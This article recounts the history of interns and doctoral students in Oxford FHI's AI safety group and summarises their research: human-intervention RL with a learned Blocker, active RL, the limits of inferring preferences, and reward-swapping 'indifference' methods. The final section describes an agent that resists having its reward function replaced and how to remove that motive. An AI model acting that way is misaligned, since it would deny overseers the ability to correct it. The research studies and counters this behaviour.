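# Interns, visiting researchers and doctoral students in the AI safety group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

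## How did junior researchers come to work on AI safety at FHI?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was open at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024, studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction and the effects of advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it within the Faculty of Philosophy, initially for three years, with money from the entrepreneur James Martin. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), one of its earliest researchers, recalls a staff of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists who were partly sheltered from ordinary academic pressures.

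AI safety gradually became a main subject at FHI. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and the book became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines far more capable than people. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety, which is research on how to design and train AI systems to do what people want. Owain Evans joined in 2015. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in philosophy from MIT, with a machine learning researcher as one of his two supervisors, then a postdoctoral post at FHI and, from 2017, a post as research scientist.

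Armstrong and Evans became the group's main mentors, and they offered rather different training. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported in its update for the first quarter of 2017 that Armstrong was developing ideas on oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), AI with a low impact on its surroundings, and agents that people can safely interrupt. Evans had just finished an online book on programming models of agents and a paper on human input into machine learning.

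Many of the group's projects used the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward. The reward function is the rule that scores what the agent does. In a video game, it might be the points on the screen. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation, and training adjusts it to increase reward over time. Safety researchers worry about the mistakes an agent must make in order to learn, and about reward functions written by hand, which may leave out things that people care about. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses someone's behaviour to work out the reward function, or preferences, they act on. If this worked reliably, nobody would have to write the reward function by hand.

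### The internship

In 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute advertised paid internships in technical AI safety. The internships lasted two and a half months or longer, and interns had to be free to come to Oxford for about twelve weeks. Each intern would work on a specific project. Earlier interns had worked on a software library for inverse reinforcement learning, on reinforcement learning (RL) with a human teacher, and on active learning for RL, in which the agent has to decide when finding out its reward is worth the penalty for doing so.

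FHI's formal requirements were modest. It wanted applicants with fluent English and a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field. Research experience was desirable but not required, and FHI asked for no particular degree. Applicants sent a CV and a short statement of interest that covered any experience of machine learning and programming. Applications for summer 2018 had already closed, but FHI was accepting them on a rolling basis for starts from September.

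FHI had few places and told applicants so. It asked for permission to pass their papers on to partner organisations and encouraged them to consider positions there too. Applicants it turned down could therefore still be noticed by another group in what was then a very small field.

### Arrivals in 2017

FHI's quarterly updates for 2017 show most clearly how interns joined a named researcher on a project already under way. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) lists William Saunders, Girish Sastry and Neal Jean as new interns helping Evans with research and engineering on how to prevent catastrophes while an RL agent trains. Evans's team had by then completed its paper on human intervention in RL. The interns' arrival dates are only approximate. Evans lists a 2016 talk at the University of Toronto under that paper's title, so the project was probably running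 well before FHI announced the interns.

Clare Lyle arrived in the same quarter as a research intern with Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy, and helped with a workshop report on AI and security. By the next update, from the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), she was working with Evans and Sebastian Schulze on active RL. Interns could evidently change subject and supervisor within months. Evans had meanwhile begun another project with Jean, who came from Stanford, and with Sastry, Ryan Carey and Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research organisation Ought.

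Junior researchers joined the institute's policy side in equally varied ways. Tamay Besiroglu came as an intern to model AI races with game theory. Baobao Zhang, a doctoral candidate at Yale, was a junior visiting scholar at Nuffield College. Jade Leung joined the strategy team while doing a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) in international relations, before FHI offered any doctoral scholarships.

FHI and DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google owns, held monthly joint seminars for their safety researchers, and Evans presented the human intervention work at one of them in 2017. Jan Leike was a research associate of FHI while employed at DeepMind. These ties gave FHI interns an early connection to one of the few industrial laboratories with a safety team, although the updates do not show which interns attended the seminars. At the end of the year, the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) was still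 advertising an internship in AI safety and reinforcement learning, and expected to announce more posts in technical AI safety.

### Visits, fellowships and short collaborations

From 2018, FHI added more formal routes alongside the internship. Sandberg writes that its staff had often found applicants for research jobs too narrow in their interests, and that FHI created the Research Scholars Programme in response. The programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to find their subject. The institute's *Open Positions at FHI* describes the options later open to people who were not yet established researchers in the field.

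| Route | Length | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Summer Research Fellowship | 6 to 8 weeks | Joined as part of a cohort; any subject of interest to FHI |
| AI Alignment Fellowship | 3 months or more | Research on the theory or design of AI that acts as people intend |
| Academic visit | Days to a year | An FHI researcher had to agree to act as host; funding possible |
| Research Scholars Programme | 2 years | For people before a doctorate, or postdocs changing field |
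| DPhil scholarship | The doctorate | Required a place on an Oxford DPhil first |

Short stays were normal even for staff. FHI preferred contracts of two or three years because Oxford made dismissal almost impossible, and Sandberg guesses that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired. Leaving after a summer or a year therefore did not necessarily mean that a junior researcher had failed.

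Academic visitors needed a willing host, but the two mentors, Evans and Armstrong, sometimes looked for collaborators themselves. *AI Safety Research Project Ideas* invited students, postdocs and summer fellows to join them on projects of two to six months. The call gives a deadline of 20 June without a year, but other forum posts from late May and June 2021 link to it, so it dates from 2021. Armstrong proposed three projects. One was about how an AI system could extend human values to situations where the old concepts no longer apply. In another, the collaborator would build simulated agents with preferences and biases, train a classifier to deduce the preferences, and count how many assumptions about the agents the classifier needed. The third was about the dangers of teaching an AI system about human values, since this knowledge might increase its power faster than its safety. Evans wanted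 collaborators on large language models such as GPT-3, especially to make them more accurate, helpful and transparent.

Applicants to work with Evans needed some background in machine learning but no formal credential, and a blog post could count as evidence of research experience. Funding was possible but not promised. The call is evidence only that Evans offered to collaborate. A reader later asked in a comment whether any collaboration had come of it.

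### Doctoral students

FHI could not admit doctoral students itself, because Oxford's departments do that, so the scholarships it launched in 2018, for students starting in 2019-20, relied on the ordinary admissions process. According to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, candidates applied to a department by its January deadline, and FHI invited recommended candidates to apply for funding only after the departments had made their offers. FHI offered up to eight awards, which were open to economists, philosophers and students of public policy as well as computer scientists and mathematicians. Scholars took their degree in the department, under a supervisor there, and received full funding, a desk at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme.

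Other doctoral students were FHI "affiliates", and the difference seems to have been who funded them. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* reports that Ondrej Bajgar left the scholars programme for an Oxford DPhil in autonomous intelligent machines, funded by a British research council and DeepMind, and that FHI appointed him a DPhil affiliate. Affiliation cost FHI little and kept it in touch with students across the university. OxCAV's *Current and Former Members*, the membership list of an Oxford group that works on the verification and control of computer systems, lists three doctoral students as FHI affiliates.

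### Who paid

For most of its first decade, FHI pursued funding and sometimes took on research outside its main interests to get it. That changed after *Superintelligence* was published. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, awarded FHI researchers $1.8m in its first round of grants. Evans lists two Future of Life Institute grants that he held jointly with Stuhlmüller. The first was $227,000 for work on inferring human values (2015–2018), and the second was $225,000 for work on breaking hard questions into small steps that people can answer (2018–2021).

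Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, then became the main funder. By Sandberg's figures, it gave £1.6m in 2017 (FHI's own update at the time put it at roughly £1.7m) and £13.3m in 2018. FHI expected to spend about £1.3m in 2017, so the second grant alone equalled about ten years of spending at that rate. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records a further $939,263 in February 2020 for doctoral students, and the foundation made two more grants, totalling £1,298,023, for hiring research scholars. By 2020, a lack of money no longer limited the number of junior researchers.

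### The freeze and the closure

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors who worked wherever a desk would fit. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy began a freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3m stayed unspent. Sandberg blames the freeze for the departure of lead researchers and especially of the junior cohort. Evans and Armstrong put out their call for collaborators in the middle of the freeze. A project with an outside student may have been easier to arrange than a job at that time, though neither of them gave that as a reason.

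Sandberg was an insider and admits that his account is not unbiased. FHI's closing statement describes the freeze in almost the same words, so the two accounts are hardly independent. In 2024 the journalist Tom Ough interviewed people on several sides for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Every former staff member he spoke to believed that the faculty intended the restrictions to stifle FHI's work. He also heard that FHI had a reputation for being difficult, with staff travelling without risk assessments, using the wrong email system and leaving the faculty with the bill for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom's delegation and his neglect of relations with the university. Sandberg also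 concedes that FHI invested too little in those relations.

According to Ough, the freeze began in late 2020 and stopped the intake of research scholars as well as staff, with occasional negotiated exceptions. By June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has said little about why it closed the institute. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational bandwidth. He denied any connection with the racist email from 1996 for which he apologised and was investigated in 2023, and Oxford has not contradicted him. In its own statement to Ough, Oxford referred only to regular reviews of the best structures for research. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell,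 quotes a spokesperson who called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. None of this explains why a well-funded institute could not hire, and Oxford has largely not responded to the former staff's account of that.

### Five people and their ties to FHI

There appears to be no public roster of FHI's interns, visitors and doctoral students. The institute lost the ability to update its website in 2022, and a landing page replaced the site when the institute closed. Evans keeps a personal list of his former mentees on his own site. For others, the evidence comes from old updates, joint papers and biographical notes, and its strength varies considerably.

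Saunders and Sastry are the clear cases, since FHI itself announced them as interns in 2017 and named their supervisor and their project.

Sören Mindermann's position at FHI is less clear, and "collaborator" is the safest description. He and Armstrong wrote *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), a paper on the limits of IRL, yet FHI's four updates for that year do not mention him. According to *Sören Mindermann*, a short profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which belonged to FHI until 2021. The profile gives no dates or title. He may have been an affiliate, as Bajgar was, but the profile does not mention this. DeepMind funded his doctorate at Oxford under the machine learning researcher Yarin Gal, so he did not depend on an FHI scholarship. Mindermann was also the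 second author of a 2021 study of government measures against COVID-19, which Sandberg counts among FHI's contributions.

There is even less evidence that Xavier O'Rourke held a place at FHI. It consists of one paper with Armstrong, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), on how to change an agent's reward without giving it a motive to interfere. Joint authorship shows only that the two men worked together, and the 2017 updates don't mention O'Rourke either.

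Michael Cohen was an Oxford doctoral student when he told a House of Commons committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone, as Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* reported. Sandberg lists him among the FHI staff who addressed Parliament, but uses "staff" loosely, since the list also includes Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who spoke at the same hearing. The list is good evidence that Cohen was connected with FHI, but it does not show whether he was a scholar or an affiliate.

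## What did the interns working with Owain Evans build and find?

Evans's projects with interns and visitors, most of them from 2016 to 2018, faced the same practical difficulty: people can often tell a learning system which actions are harmful and which results are good, but they work slowly, and the system may need millions of examples. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, the slides for a 2017 talk, Evans set three requirements for a system that learns to serve someone's values. It should eventually reach the right behaviour, get there without excessive data, and do no serious harm while learning. He had a project for each requirement: an online textbook on modelling people's choices, research on agents that take a penalty to see their rewards, and a scheme for human intervention during training. Saunders and Sastry are listed first and second on the paper about human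 intervention.

### Why trial and error needs catastrophes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an RL agent could learn a task without making a single catastrophic mistake. They defined a catastrophe as any action that the agent's human overseer would find unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

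Most deep RL agents of the time were "model-free". They learned directly from experience which actions bring reward, and had no model of the world to predict the consequences of an action they had never tried. Such an agent learns that hitting a pedestrian is bad only from the low reward it gets after doing so, or after doing something very similar. A larger penalty cannot prevent the first accident, because the agent has to cause the accident to receive the penalty. One accident would probably not be enough either. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that the agent would have to run people over and receive the penalty many times.

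The team considered two ways around this. An agent could make its mistakes in a simulation, but nobody could simulate people accurately, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. An agent could also begin by imitating a careful human, which would make it much safer at the start, but any departure from the human's behaviour might be dangerous, and further RL could bring catastrophic actions back. The team concluded that a person had to watch and be ready to step in, as safety drivers do in self-driving cars. Evans's slides illustrate how much work this can take with the example of Google's cars, which had driven 3 million miles on public roads and in 2016 still needed their drivers to intervene about once every 5,100 miles.

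### How HIRL worked

The team's scheme, Human Intervention RL (HIRL), placed a person between the agent and its environment, which in the experiments was an Atari video game. At each step the agent proposed an action, and the overseer, watching the screen, let it through if it was safe. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty instead of the usual reward.

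Saunders and Sastry did the overseeing themselves. They watched every frame for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could react in time. The software stored each situation and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer had blocked the action.

The team then paused the game and used these records to train the Blocker, an image-recognition network that predicted whether the overseer would have blocked an action. Missing a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of the scheme, but blocking a harmless action would only make the game harder to learn. The team could therefore start with a very cautious Blocker, which stopped many safe actions, and relax it just enough for the agent to learn the game.

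Finally, the Blocker replaced the human and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stayed in place permanently, because the agent might still try a catastrophic action at random or forget what it had learned. HIRL did not depend on how the agent worked internally, so researchers could attach a finished Blocker to a different agent without repeating the hours of human oversight.

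### Three Atari games

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the team defined one for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

With HIRL, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000, though the aim was to prevent them all. The Blocker was unreliable when catastrophes took varied forms.

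The team had also chosen catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. Saunders and Sastry did not need to be good at the games. Many real accidents are harder to prevent. In an example from Evans's slides, a truck is speeding on a slippery road, and the decisive mistake comes well before the crash. The experiments therefore tested HIRL under fairly favourable conditions.

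For comparison, the team trained agents that were penalized for catastrophes but were not blocked after the period of human oversight ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could win in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The algorithm for Space Invaders reduced every reward to plus or minus one, which made the comparison in that game less reliable. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. They also earned less reward than the HIRL agents, so blocking did not seem to have made the games harder to learn.

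The HIRL agent in Pong might have repeated heavily penalized actions for either of two reasons. It chose its actions partly at random, so it might sometimes have picked a bad one by chance. It might also have been forgetting, because once an agent avoids a catastrophe, it gets no new examples of how bad the catastrophe is, and further training on other experiences can gradually overwrite what it learned. To test these explanations, the team switched off the randomness and the learning separately and counted how often the agent attempted a catastrophe.

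| Catastrophes attempted per episode of Pong | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the agent's preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

When the team removed the randomness while the agent was still learning, the catastrophe rate rose. It fell only when learning stopped, which strongly suggests that forgetting was the cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between about one in a billion and 0.3. In principle, therefore, an agent trained only with penalties will cause occasional catastrophes for as long as training lasts. The team ran this test only in Pong, so it does not establish why the penalised agents failed in the other two games.

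### Why the method would not scale

Four hours of a person's time is cheap, but the team wanted to know what a harder task would cost. They estimated the overseer's time with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time the person spends watching, t is the average time the person needs to judge one observation, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs for its training. The remaining term, ρ, is the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones, so the person has to judge ρ × N observations in total.

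For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Their product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, which is close to the time the overseers actually spent.

The work took so little human time because a new agent constantly tries the catastrophic action. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the team had started with an agent that already behaved this well, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of watching without a break. At eight hours a day, that is roughly 333 working days to teach a classifier that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen. A person has to wait longer for the mistakes that train the Blocker when the agent starts out better behaved.

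The other terms are hard to reduce much. People need at least a tenth of a second to judge an observation, and a Blocker needs a substantial number of examples to learn to miss almost no catastrophes. Some catastrophes also occur only late in a task. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. The team estimated that overseeing it would take a person at least a year. At the pace of the Pong experiment, it would take about two and a half years. The team concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more complex environments such as Minecraft.

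They suggested two ways to reduce the time people spent supervising. An agent could seek out catastrophes early in training, while a person was watching, or the system could call the person only when the agent came near danger or entered unfamiliar territory. But a system that decides when to call a person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, and the Blocker had much the same problem.

The three-page conference version, which has the same title, was more optimistic. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) left out Road Runner and stressed the labour that HIRL had saved in Space Invaders, where the overseer labelled about 40,000 frames in 4 hours. They estimated that overseeing all 5 million frames of training would take 125 hours. At the rate they give, it would take 500, so they seem to have understated their own saving. Some later readers also overstated the result. *Efficiently Combining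 Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes *Trial without Error* as work that could train agents without a single catastrophe, which was true of only two of the three games.

### Human labour in later work

Researchers studying learning from human feedback were already trying to reduce the human labour needed in a different way. In June 2017, a month before *Trial without Error* came out, DeepMind (2017) described a system that learned a goal from the judgments of people with no technical experience. In some cases 30 minutes of feedback was enough, even for a new skill such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Evans compares the two approaches in his slides. People who judge an agent's past behaviour can work through it in batches and at their own pace, so the method suits fast tasks. However, they see a catastrophe only after it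 has happened, so they can only limit how many follow, whereas HIRL used more labour in order to prevent even the first.

By 2020 Saunders hoped for methods that did not need a person to watch, for example a Blocker that researchers train in advance. He still thought HIRL usefully illustrated that people often find it easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one.

The labour problem remains. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, operators of systems that rely on human takeovers generally still have to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps the human as a backup. This resembles HIRL's handover to the Blocker, except that the second agent keeps learning alongside the robot.

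### The framework behind HIRL

HIRL grew out of an earlier project with visitors and outside collaborators. Evans lists David Abel, David Krueger, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan as his mentees for 2016. The list does not show how long any of them spent in Oxford. Abel was at Brown University and Krueger was at the University of Montreal.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) proposed "protocol programs", which let a person guide any RL agent. Many methods for guiding agents already existed, but most suited only one type of agent. A protocol program sits between the agent and its environment and can change what the agent observes, which of its actions take effect and what rewards it receives, without access to the agent's internal workings. Blocking a bad action, adjusting a reward and training in simulation are all special cases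 of this scheme.

Abel and colleagues also showed that the human's knowledge need not be perfect. If the person can estimate the long-run value of every action to within some error β, the program can block every action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. This rule never blocks the best action, and every action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best. The guarantee applies to each choice separately, so small losses could still add up over a long series of choices.

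In a simplified version of Pong with a speed limit for the paddle, an agent that the program kept below the limit did much better than one that only received penalties. The penalised agent had nearly caught up after 400,000 actions, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. No person took part, since a short program could check the paddle's speed. An appendix sketches how a classifier might learn to take over from a human in more complex environments, which Saunders and Sastry later tried. Evans (2017) outlined the same plan that January in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* and named efficiency and robust generalisation as its problems, both of which arose in the Atari experiments.

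### Agents that pay to see their rewards

In ordinary RL, the agent sees its reward after every action. But sometimes a person has to supply the rewards, which takes time or money. Active RL therefore deducts a fixed amount from the agent's total each time it chooses to see its reward. Rewards count towards the total whether or not the agent sees them. Suppose, for example, that a medical trial costs £5,000 for each additional patient doctors evaluate. If two treatments still look almost equal after 200 patients, the trial should stop at some point.

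In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 workshop paper posted online in 2020, Krueger, Evans and colleagues began with the simplest case, a choice among several options with unknown average payoffs. They showed that the best strategy is to pay for information for a while and then stop for good. If information isn't worth paying for at one step, it won't be worth paying for at the next, because the agent has learned nothing in between and has less time left to use anything new.

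Deciding when to stop observing is harder. Each observation carries a penalty that makes the current step worse, so many standard exploration methods never observe and therefore learn nothing. Krueger and colleagues proposed that the agent should estimate how many observations it would take to change which option it rates best, and keep observing only while the total penalty for them is small compared with the expected loss from settling now. In their tests this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it coped better when the penalty changed.

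In tasks with several steps, an agent gains nothing by paying to learn the value of a situation it cannot avoid, such as the opening position in chess. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes an agent that simulates many possible futures before deciding whether to pay. Agents using an existing planning algorithm almost never paid, because the simulated agents didn't use the information they bought, so it seemed worthless. Schulze and Evans let the simulated agents learn as they went along. Sebastian Schulze was a doctoral student at Oxford, funded by Dyson. Clare Lyle contributed early work and devised one of the test problems.

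Their algorithm was close to optimal on very small problems. On 25 random problems of moderate size it earned 60.2 on average, against 55.7 for a simple rule that requests the first few observations of each action and then stops. The simple rule did better on longer tasks, and in the hardest one it scored 42.9 out of a possible 50, against 32.9 for the new algorithm. Planning carefully when to request observations evidently required too many simulations to be practical on large tasks.

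### Predicting careful judgments

A person may need hours to check a lecture for errors, but their impression after 30 seconds may still be informative. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict people's slow judgments from many fast ones and a few slow ones. Chris Cundy, Zachary Kenton and Thomas McGrath worked on the project at Oxford, and Ryan Carey and Andrew Schreiber at Ought. Neal Jean and Sastry had done important early work.

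The project was meant to help make AI safe. One proposal for safe AI is a system that acts as a person would choose to act, but this is only attractive if the system imitates what people decide after careful thought. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project to "distillation", which means training fast systems to predict the results of slower and better human reasoning.

The team collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, mostly volunteers from social media. Some questions required rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others were about whether a politician's statement was true, and participants could search the web to answer them. Participants gave a probability after 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it twice over the next few minutes.

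The dataset did not serve its purpose, and Evans and colleagues explained why. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team had hoped. Differences between people were so hard to separate from noise that the best two-thirds of participants might all have been equally skilled. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each type, the algorithms could not learn which questions people find difficult. One of the two best methods relied on how other people had answered a question, without using any information about who was answering or what the question was about.

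The one mildly encouraging result was that fast judgments carried useful information. On the estimation questions, predicting 50% every time gave an average squared error of 0.138. The best method reduced this to 0.098 with all the training data, and another method reached 0.112 even when the team withheld about 97% of the slow judgments. Evans and colleagues still advised others to build a better dataset, with tasks that reward longer thought, before drawing conclusions about the approach.

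### A textbook on modelling people

The online textbook, agentmodels.org, deals with people whose behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. Evans wrote it with Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan. It teaches readers to write small programs that choose actions based on preferences and beliefs, and then to work backwards from actions to the preferences and beliefs behind them, which is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). According to FHI, the book moves from single decisions to long sequences, and readers can edit and run all the code in their browser.

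Its main lesson is that a program can misjudge what people want if it ignores their mistakes. Suppose someone resolves to save money and then spends it as soon as their salary arrives. A program that assumes people choose rationally will infer that they never wanted to save. If it allows for a bias towards immediate rewards, it can explain both the resolution and the spending, and will reach a quite different estimate of what the person wants. Ignoring false beliefs causes similar errors, since people may walk to a shop only because they do not know it is closed.

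The textbook reported no new experiment. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT lists it as an additional resource on *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, a page of learning materials. The textbook's approach is demanding because a program can correct for someone's biases only after its author has specified which biases the person might have.

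## What did Mindermann, O'Rourke and Cohen show about preferences and reward?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that a program that infers people's preferences could not discover their biases just by watching them, however long it watched. Xavier O'Rourke worked with Armstrong on how to control an agent whose reward function may be wrong, and Michael Cohen asked what a very capable agent would do even if its reward were well chosen. Their work was almost entirely theoretical.

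### One behaviour, many explanations

Suppose a woman chooses between cake and salad at lunch every day, and always takes the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann divide her behaviour into two parts. Her reward function, R, records what she wants. Her planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including her biases and bad habits. Together they must produce the policy π that an observer sees:

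p(R) = π

An IRL program sees only π and has to recover R. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the program even starts with perfect knowledge of the policy, so it can predict every lunch. At least four explanations still fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful machine should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | Cake 1, salad 0 | Cake |
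| Always picks the worst option | Cake −1, salad 0 | Salad |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Cake 0, salad 0 | Either |
| Sensible, but gives in to temptation | Salad somewhat better than cake | Salad |

Most people would find the last explanation plausible, or perhaps a milder version of the first. The other two seem absurd, but the lunches are consistent with them too, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner ignores it. The woman could lose a lot, because whatever the machine does, the loss under some reward function would be at least half the largest possible.

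Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity in IRL. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considered agents that always choose the best actions for their reward function. Part of the ambiguity was harmless, since doubling every reward does not change an agent's preferences. An experimenter could remove the rest by watching the agent in new environments, such as a rearranged maze. This does not work for an agent that may be irrational, because an odd choice in the new maze could reflect either an odd preference or a mistake.

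### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When many theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and showed that absurd explanations count as very simple by this measure.

Any planner and reward function that fit the woman's behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, since a program only has to apply one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. But the absurd explanations are also easy to build from the policy. One of them gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that picks the highest number. That takes only a few extra lines of code. If K is the length of the shortest program, then

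K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(simplest explanation) + c

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. The qualification matters, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single character.

The same method can also describe a person's preferences in reverse. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward function describes the woman as trying to get as little as possible of the opposite of what she wants, which leads to exactly the same behavior. The new program is only a few characters longer, so a machine choosing by simplicity alone would have almost no reason to favor her real preferences over their exact reverse.

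Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence was that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's behaviour has to include the size of such effects. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when a researcher argues with them.

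This evidence is rather weak. It shows that the sensible explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might contain real preferences and biases. The argument might also wrongly count against looking for simple laws in physics. A "law of nature" that merely lists everything that happens fits every observation, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws. However, physicists mainly need correct predictions, and all four explanations of the lunches predict cake tomorrow. A machine that is supposed to help the woman also needs to know which part of her behaviour is preference and which part is error. The reversed explanation remains a problem even if the conjecture is false.

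The conclusion was that designers must add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, because observation cannot supply these. A designer might assume, for instance, that choices people later regret are more likely to be mistakes. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. In a later post, *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong describes preferences as something an observer attributes to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not just to predict what people will do.

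According to a note on the paper, Mindermann did the work at FHI. Armstrong is listed first in the 2017 version and Mindermann in the version published at the 2018 NeurIPS conference, but both versions credit them equally.

### What IRL can still identify

Later research has mostly asked how accurate the assumptions need to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied the usual models of behaviour, including perfect rationality and rationality with random errors, and found that a very small mistake in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out exactly how far someone's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. These limits are more useful to a designer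 than a general impossibility result, but they also suggest that roughly correct assumptions may not be enough.

An observer who makes strong enough assumptions can identify the reward exactly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites one such assumption from van der Laan and colleagues, that the observer knows of some policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. In the lunch example, the observer might know that tossing a coin between cake and salad is worth nothing to the woman on average. The observer would have to learn this from something other than her choices, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect.

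People's behavior also changes as they learn. For example, someone may order a bad dish for weeks because they have not tried the others. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work that allowed for human error still assumed that a person's policy stays fixed.

### Compensating an agent for a new reward

If designers are likely to get the reward function wrong, they will want to replace it later. But an agent that maximises the old reward has a reason to resist, because after the change it will stop pursuing that reward. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke describe several ways to remove this motive without understanding the reward function in detail. O'Rourke was at the Australian National University and lists FHI as a second affiliation, which is better evidence of a place there than co-authorship alone.

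One method is to compensate the agent. Suppose it expects 10 more points under its old reward function and only 4 under the new one. At the moment of the switch, the designers pay it 6. It now expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by preventing the switch or by causing it. In general the payment is

C = V(old) − V(new)

where V(old) is the most the agent could still expect under the old reward, and V(new) is what it expects under the new one. The payment has to depend on what the agent has done. If it were always 6, the agent could prepare for the switch, raise its prospects under the new reward from 4 to 7, and finish with 13. With the formula, the payment falls to 3 and the preparation is worthless. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that such an agent acts before the switch as if the old reward would last, and afterwards pursues the new one.

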